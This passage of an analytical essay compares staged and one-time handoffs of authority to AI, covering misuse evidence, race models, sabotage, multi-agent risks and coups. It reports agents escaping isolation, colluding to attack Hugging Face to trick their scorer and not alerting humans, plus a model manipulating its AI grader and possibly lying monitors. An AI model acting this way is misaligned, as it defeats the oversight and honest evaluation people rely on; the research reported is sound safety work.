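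The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants with AI came to think it less useful as the weeks went by. These findings fit poorly with written tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Either those tests miss something that matters in the laboratory, or beginners don't know how to use the models well.

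Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results also don't cover trained biologists, who may need help with different steps, or models released since. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, already scores higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about models as capable as those anyone can now download, but much less informative about the models a project would worry about three years into a handoff.

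Evidence of harm is stronger for cyberattacks. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude is a closed model, so the attackers did not have to wait for the capability to spread. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In that case, defenders had only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to act.

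None of these cases came close to destroying or disempowering humanity, but they show that people misuse AI when it is useful to them and that the companies' safeguards don't always prevent this. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model would get less far against a well-run organization than it did in those tests.

### One person in millions

Even if very few people want to cause a catastrophe, a large enough population will contain some of them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Cities could not survive for long in such a world, because someone would always be angry, deluded or ambitious enough to destroy one. His hypothesis, which he did not claim to have proved, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point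 make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance.

Partial prevention works badly when many people can cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could each cause one, and one in ten thousand would try in any given year, for a total of a hundred attempts. Stopping 90 percent of them would leave an average of ten successes a year. Stopping 99 percent would leave an average of one, which gives about a 37 percent chance of a year without a catastrophe. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the authorities would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

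Here, prevention reduces the danger in proportion to the number of attempts it stops. The threshold exists only because the initial danger is so large. Halving a hazard rate of 6 percent a year leaves 3 percent, which is well worth doing, but halving an expected hundred catastrophes a year still leaves fifty, so it is nearly useless.

This supports the threshold premise but gives little support to the case for a one-time transfer after a year. With a hundred attempts a year and nobody to stop them, the world would not survive the eight months between the capability's release and the transfer. The stabilizing actor would have to be in place before the capability became public, or someone would have to keep it from becoming public at all.

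The second option looks unlikely to work over long periods. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguished between restricting the most advanced AI at any moment and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. She thinks the first can be practical because the most advanced systems need enormous computing clusters, but restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year as the price falls. She compares it to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were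 somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

### What defenders can do with the lag

Toner accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that someone will attempt them. She proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Bernardi and colleagues similarly define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests that defenders use the best available models to build better security tools, and that governments help the operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their practices. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks sooner, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccines that can be produced quickly. She also favors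 modest delays in open releases to lengthen the buffer.

AI can help strengthen defenses before any AI system has the authority to stabilize the world. A government could let an AI find and repair software flaws, and each repair would protect everyone who installed it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

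Encryption is one test of how long adaptation takes. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a method that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, the company could not turn the method into a practical attack and shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government. Days later, eight technology companies backed a government call to move to newer encryption. Officials want that move finished by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

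The warning came early, from models the public did not have, and companies and governments responded within days. But the upgrade will take about four years, and open models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. If a practical attack appeared at the frontier, open models might be able to repeat it long before most organizations had upgraded. Voluntary delays so far have been too short to help much. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

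How much partial authority helps therefore depends on the danger. It helps most against ordinary cyberattacks, because most of them do limited damage and each improvement in security prevents some of it. Vaccines and protective equipment also help incrementally, since they reduce the toll of any outbreak, including natural ones. Screening DNA orders and protecting model weights are closer to all-or-nothing. An attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen, and if five companies have equally dangerous models, excellent security at four doesn't help much against a thief who can choose the fifth.

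Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that might take over. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. If many groups can build an AI able to overpower humanity, and each is likely to lose control of it, stopping most of them achieves little, as the threshold premise requires. Better network security might still make it harder for such an AI to copy itself or seize weapons, but its effect on the AI would be much less predictable than its effect on human criminals.

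## Which kind of handoff makes racing worse?

The risk of the transfer itself depends on a project's rivals as well as on how long the project prepares. A month of testing uses up a month of lead time, so a developer that fears losing has a reason to test less, even if it would rather be careful. Both kinds of handoff can increase this fear, a staged handoff by keeping rivals in contention for longer and a one-time transfer by making losing worse.

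### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of this pressure, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect these probabilities, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

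A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. When *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

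Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then chooses the same level of safety and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, because it gets *s* on average instead of *s*(1 − *e*). But its own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*, since the extra danger matters only if it wins. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

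*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

When *µ* = 1, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, would tie with the least capable team taking none. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

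Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
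| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised the modelers. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its lead over the runner-up limits how careful it can be. With a lead of Δ, its safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. If it took more care, the runner-up would do better by dropping its own precautions and overtaking, so a close race is dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With only this private knowledge, adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough. Otherwise, more teams make the race more dangerous.

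### What the model implies for each handoff

The model was designed for building AI rather than for handoffs, but it suggests what to compare. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. A staged handoff probably raises the number of teams, since public models trail the frontier by months and the handoff may last years. A one-time transfer probably raises enmity, because whoever comes second may lose any say in how the world is run.

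Suppose a project planning a one-time transfer faces one rival, with an enmity of 0.9 on each side. Staging the transfer lets the field grow to five teams but lowers enmity to 0.3, because no single step is final. The chance of disaster is then 44 percent with the one-time transfer and 33 percent with staging. If staging lowered enmity only to 0.5, its risk would be 60 percent. When the field grows from two teams to five, staging is safer only if it reduces enmity by more than 60 percent. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the comparison can't establish which handoff is safer, but it shows that the answer depends on enmity as well as the number of teams.

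The length of the handoff also matters. Armstrong and colleagues describe how a long race reaches a dangerous equilibrium as one team cuts its safety a little, the others respond, and the process repeats. A race that ends within months might stop before safety has fallen far, so it counts against staging that a handoff lasting years gives this process time to reach the equilibrium.

A project with a rival a month behind would also be tempted to rush the stages of a gradual handoff, by shortening the waits between grants of authority or starting the next step before the last evaluation had finished. It could then spend longer on the handoff than a one-time transfer would take and learn little more. A project planning a one-time transfer would be tempted to rush its testing beforehand, but it would have to resist for less time.

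### How rivals react to a bid for control

In the model, teams can only choose how careful to be. In practice they could also attack one another, and the prospect of a one-time transfer may give them a reason to.

Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the damage begins years before any transfer. It considers a team that plans to use safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking, sabotage or threats. Rival companies would hear of the plan, for instance from former staff, and race harder to keep some control over the future and try their own ideas about safety. They would also fear being hurt if a raid on their hardware went wrong. Outsiders would be reluctant to work with the team, and its members would come to distrust one another as it grew. In the race model's terms, announcing a pivotal act raises enmity before anyone has an AI that could carry it out.

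Critch agrees that the world can't safely let every project continue, but he denies that the first careful team must therefore stop the rest itself. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible, and those people can help bring in regulation. He also wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers aren't the ones planning to build them. His objection is therefore mostly about who acts, and it is much weaker against a single transfer by a body that rivals already accept. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepts that involving many people and institutions takes more coordination, but thinks it may require less extreme risk-taking.

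One reader replied that people favor pivotal acts because they are more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake. The reader added, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another asked why a leading project with safe AI couldn't protect people by deploying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping others reach compromises, without shutting anyone down. Critch's case is strongest if at least one of these alternatives works.

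The stakes are higher when states race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. It assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. These assumptions give a state a reason to race, but they give its rivals an equally good reason to stop it before it finishes, because afterwards their nuclear weapons may no longer deter anyone. A rival might judge a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional weapons, less dangerous than waiting.

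Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what ASI would do, don't know how close the project is, or expect to win themselves. If the rivals don't understand ASI, they aren't racing, so the state has no need to hurry. If they expect to win, the race must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. The remaining case depends on keeping the project's progress secret, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely to work.

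Authority to stop anyone on Earth from building dangerous AI would look much like a decisive military advantage to a state outside the arrangement. The threat of attack therefore applies both to a one-time transfer and to a staged handoff that ends with the same authority, which rivals would have longer to see coming. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a gradual route to military dominance is unlikely to succeed, because other states would intervene well before the end. Staging reassures rivals only if they can act at the intermediate steps, such as by inspecting the AI systems, joining the project or getting the next step postponed. If they can't, each step shows them that they have less time left to stop the handoff.

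### Sabotage as the default

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it already restrains states. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that thinks a rival is close to dominance can begin with espionage and move to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data. It can then escalate to openly attacking the data center's cooling or power supply, then to bombing the building, and then to threatening other targets. It has a motive whether or not the rival can control its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the rival dictate terms.

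They doubt that a project could protect itself. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, though it isn't meant to last for decades. To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they want states to make clear how serious an escalation each action would be, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

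If they are right, no single state can complete either kind of handoff against its rivals' wishes. The threat of sabotage would also discourage reckless states, which is part of a stabilizing actor's job. It wouldn't discourage terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose guarding against them with controls on chips and model weights.

Their forms of sabotage mostly target training runs and data centers, however, and a handoff of authority is harder to sabotage. Once developers have trained a system, they can store copies in many places, and granting it authority may take only an afternoon and may not be visible by satellite. A state that expected a rival to hand over authority all at once would therefore have to strike early, during training, when it had the least evidence of what the rival intended. Granting authority in stages would give both sides more chances to negotiate before anyone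 attacked, which seems a real advantage, but only if the project is willing to let rivals observe each grant.

Rivals may also fail to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not stop a project, and that neither the United States nor China would lightly go to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves rapidly. Such a project would also have the strongest reasons to make a quick one-time transfer.

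In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also argued that building superintelligence first to dominate or disarm a rival isn't a viable strategy. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it, because gradual progress would make the danger visible to both. He said an immediate deal on AI systems that improve themselves might be harder to reach.

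### Could a project avoid the race?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needed a "healthy lead" so that it could use part of that lead to get safety right. The race model supports him up to a point. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a lead of 0.8 lets the winner choose a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. But a lead as large as 0.8 may also persuade a rival that it can't win, which, according to Katzke and Futerman, gives it reason to attack. Espionage poses a related dilemma because it eliminates the lead if it works and makes force more attractive if it fails.

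Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China did not start a preventive war and then either accepted American terms or lost its regime without more harm to the United States than it could bear. The American government would also have to choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration.

A project would probably struggle to hide how close it is to ASI, because it would need huge data centers, a great deal of electricity and many specialists, all of which other governments can monitor. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The safest version of the race model requires that teams not know their own strength, but a project about to hand over authority would presumably have some idea of what its AI can do. If each team knows its own capability and hides it, secrecy can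 increase the risk between moderately hostile rivals. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 then run a 56 percent risk, compared with 42 percent if everything is public. Secrecy also makes it harder to check that anyone is keeping an agreement.

A more promising option is for rivals to hand off together, to AI systems that answer to all of them. In the race model, merging teams reduces the number of competitors, and agreeing on aims reduces enmity. With *µ* = 1, a single merged team has no reason to cut safety. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international consortium modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but say that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

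Whether rivals would agree to this depends on what kind of game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above about 11 percent, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

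That low threshold comes from the value of 10 for mutual restraint. If it were 3, each side would need to think the other at least 50 percent likely to hold back. Beliefs about safety matter too. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, which could cause human extinction, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds the ASI. A government that trusts its engineers and distrusts its rival may therefore see no trust dilemma.

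The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman discuss, see another problem with inspection. They argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often see enough to threaten the other side's security. An ASI project may be easier to inspect than most weapons because its size would distinguish it from ordinary commercial AI. That would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect widely available hardware to be enough for training in the long run.

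Ord thinks people give up on inspection too quickly. He told Wiblin that the superpowers proved they were giving up bombers by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to photograph. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy matching numbers of AI chips. But the bomber scheme took years to devise, and a joint transfer would probably take years to negotiate, while outside dangers continued. If they reached a deal, the rivals could transfer authority in a single step without any of them having won, which would remove most of the reason to race or attack.

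AI systems might shorten the negotiations. Rendall and colleagues say that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and might let states make binding commitments, though states could use the same ability to make threats more credible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that examines code inside a rival's facility and reports only whether the facility is breaking the rules, whereas a human inspector would inevitably learn secrets. The AI inspector would need very little authority, so this is an argument for giving AI systems some limited jobs before any large transfer. However, both sides would have to trust the same system, and it could give false reports if it was scheming.

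### Do competitors slow down on their own?

The case for hurrying to create a stabilizing actor would be weaker if rivals reliably held back without being forced to. Statements by political and industry leaders in 2026 mostly suggest that they would not. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, Donald Trump played down calls for a slowdown, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. Rendall and colleagues report that his administration and other critics of regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, the same fear that drives the race model.

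In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026 he was among those calling for a slower pace. That call is some evidence for a trust dilemma, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would do better by racing while the others held back than by joining them in restraint. But a company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, and it can do so sincerely while continuing at full speed until the others agree.

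Governments have not always acted as if they were in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They see none of the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work they cite, attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the story.

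China's apparent restraint has not depended on a stabilizing actor, but it is weak evidence that competitors will hold back when doing so means giving up a lot. A government that doubts superintelligence is near, or can't get enough chips to build it, gives up little by not racing. The loosened export controls may likewise reflect commercial interests more than a wish to slow down. Stronger evidence would be a developer that kept up a precaution that put it at a disadvantage for months after its closest rival had dropped it. A staged handoff would require that kind of restraint at every step.

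## Are many partly empowered AI systems more dangerous than one?

While companies and states race, the AI systems they have already built keep running, each with whatever authority its owners have given it. A project could carry out a staged handoff with a single system, giving it more authority every few months. But a handoff that takes years will probably involve several systems, because the project may assign different jobs to different systems and its rivals have time to empower their own. According to the argument for a one-time transfer, having several partly empowered systems is itself a danger, in addition to the outside dangers that nobody has stopped yet.

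"One system" can also mean many copies of the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily duplicate a trained model, so they can spread the enormous cost of training over millions of copies. A one-time transfer would therefore probably give authority to a great many copies. The alternative is several systems that different developers trained, or that answer to different people.

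### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents that share a goal get in each other's way. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the rest. Collusion is cooperation that people didn't want, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high together.

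To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right for an ambulance, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. When the two shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers designed the experiment to produce a clash, but separately developed systems could easily end up with rules that are dangerous only in combination. For example, a government AI that shuts down rogue AI might cut off a data center that another government AI is using to keep the power grid running. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, so miscoordination is a fairly weak reason to fear having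 many superhuman systems.

Conflict and collusion could get worse as AI systems become more capable. Even systems with nothing wrong with them will conflict if each faithfully serves its own government and the governments want incompatible things. In one benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents managed a shared fishery, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Even the best of the 15 language models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. In another experiment, language models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

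Those models date from 2024 or earlier and were playing games, so their results are a poor guide to how superhuman systems would handle a real crisis. Hammond and colleagues also think AI could help settle conflicts by searching through more possible compromises, monitoring agreements and avoiding some of the errors of judgment that make human conflicts worse. The point about inherited quarrels is a better argument than the experiments because it doesn't depend on the quality of the models.

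Collusion can arise without anyone intending it. In 2017, many German gas stations began using software that adjusted their prices automatically. According to Hammond and colleagues, adopting it raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Trial and error can lead such software to set high prices, which are profitable as long as the other station's prices stay high too.

Groups of agents may also have abilities that none of their members has alone. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which people got around the safeguards of several models by combining them, though each model had seemed safe when tested separately. A cyberattack, for example, can be split into steps that each look innocent. Limiting each system's authority may therefore do little to limit the group's, and several systems that each have part of the authority needed to control the world may together have all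 of it.

The same reasoning counts against part of the case for a one-time transfer. If partly empowered systems could pool their authority to do harm, they could presumably also pool it to keep the peace. Together, they might then be closer to having enough authority to stabilize the world than any one system's permissions suggest.

### Harm that nobody answers for

When several systems contribute to a disaster, it can be unclear whose job it was to prevent it. Legal liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent could reasonably have expected the harm, possibly neither is liable, and courts have so far said little about what people should expect from AI agents. With several agents, a court also has to divide the blame.

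With a global catastrophe, acting beforehand matters much more than responding afterward. People are less likely to step in when others could, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Hammond and colleagues expect responsibility to become diffuse among AI systems too. In a staged handoff, one AI might watch orders for synthetic DNA, another data centers and a third financial transfers. A plot that leaves a small trace in each place might not alarm any of them. A single stabilizing actor would see all the traces, but only if its many copies reported what they found.

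### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating without permission is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at OpenAI.

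OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was building quickly took part.

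Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. When the researchers had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records of other attempts. The agents had already worked out how to generate the right answers and could have passed by submitting them. But a false belief spread through the message board that the scorer would read through their work to check for cheating, which led hundreds of agents to investigate a kind of scorer that OpenAI was not using.

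All three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe seem to have occurred in some form. The agents colluded, and some even gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. They also miscoordinated and quarreled. One proposed something consequential, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work after it had asked everyone to wait.

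Almost none of the agents took responsibility, either. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. One agent did refuse to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea.

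People at OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. According to the company's technical report, a team noticed message-board activity in late May, and staff who followed up an alert on June 27 found agents communicating in a similar way but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What copies can show about rivals

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". It is a less direct warning about staged handoffs. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI was running all of them in one test, without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents had no authority over anything important and did not represent rival companies or states.

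Their common origin probably made it easier for them to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was switched off. Training had reinforced the habit, and every copy of a model inherits such habits. Hammond and colleagues add that copies may have a reason to cooperate even without communicating. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and so should cooperate.

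Systems from competing developers would share fewer habits, but they would still share some because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. In the case of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, unauthorized cooperation extended to a second model, but the same company had trained both. It would be more informative to test whether models from several competing developers cooperate when given a similar opportunity.

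The incident therefore counts at least as much against a single system as against several. If a stabilizing AI ran as thousands of copies and its overseers relied on some copies to report on the rest, the copies might behave as OpenAI's agents did. Splitting authority among copies of one model adds little protection, whether it happens in stages or all at once.

The incident also shows how hard it is to prevent collusion by cutting off communication. According to Hammond and colleagues, some researchers think collusion will be easy to prevent by restricting agents' communication, or by giving them different designs, training data and goals. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed. The incident didn't test the other measures because the agents were too similar.

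### Systems that watch one another

Hammond and colleagues say that they almost entirely neglected the benefits of having many AI systems, which might include greater robustness and new ways of making each system safe. If one system fails because of a software flaw or a theft, the others can keep working. Systems with different aims can also guard against one another, while a single system with complete authority has no equal to monitor it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes models from different companies monitoring each other, an arrangement that would fail only if all of them colluded at once.

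There is some evidence that one AI model can catch another's dangerous actions. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which one model reviews another's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on past records, and the agents in those records hadn't been trying to get around that reviewer.

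Hammond and colleagues tested an agent that did have a reason to get around its reviewer. They trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on articles, posts and emails that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest score. When told that another model would do the scoring, it manipulated the scorer about 4 percent of the time and received 1,000 points on a ten-point scale. It never tried this when told that people would do the scoring. Further training that rewarded high scores quickly made the attempts more frequent. The model was weak and had just been trained on text about the trick, so the 4 percent isn't a forecast. But the result suggests that using an AI system to monitor others gives those systems a new target to manipulate.

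The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far too much material to read in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the copies tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and they could not rule out that some copies had lied. If several unrelated developers had had capable systems, the investigators could at least have chosen which one to use.

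### Who commands the stabilizing actor?

A single stabilizing AI could do exactly what its controllers want and still be a disaster if those controllers are a few people who want to rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It points out that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

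The report identifies three things that make a coup more likely. An institution's leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that is hard to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The research group Forethought says in its summary that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that established democracies are not safe from one.

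A one-time transfer to a single system brings all three of these dangers together. Its creators would have to be sure that it had no hidden loyalties before giving it more power than any army, and whoever could give it orders afterwards would almost by definition have exclusive access to it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. A secret loyalty in one provider's product would then affect only part of the government.

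A world with several projects isn't necessarily safer from coups than a world with one. The report's contents list separates concentration of power between projects from concentration within the leading ones. Competition makes it harder for one project to dominate the others, because they would have comparable AI, but it doesn't prevent a coup if one project's AI is enough to take over the country where it is based. In that case, each additional project gives another group of leaders the opportunity to seize power. Outside scrutiny of each project would still matter, and a single project might be easier to scrutinize, provided that its overseers weren't the people planning the coup.

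The risks of coups and scheming AI also tend to go together. A comment under the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and can't easily use other people to control it.

### Mistakes about values

A single actor could also go wrong without scheming or serving a tyrant. Like the honest chief executive in Kokotajlo's comparison, it might have somewhat different goals from the people it serves. If several systems were in charge of different places, people could compare the results and perhaps switch, but with only one there may be nothing to compare it with and nobody strong enough to correct it once people notice a problem.

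Developers don't yet know how to make one AI represent everyone fairly. According to Hammond and colleagues, researchers discovered only recently that the standard method of training a model on many people's preferences corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on how highly each voter ranks it. Other researchers think adding up preferences is the wrong approach. An AI that took broad authority in a single step could make one answer to the question of fair representation permanent, though a transfer limited to ending the acute risk period would leave more of the question open.

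Having several AI systems doesn't guarantee that good values survive. The systems might fight over their differences, or the most ruthless one might win. Still, a mistake by one system won't necessarily become everyone's mistake.

### Five systems against one

A simple calculation shows when several systems are more dangerous than one. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5 percent chance of turning harmful. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe alone, the chance of catastrophe is

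1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

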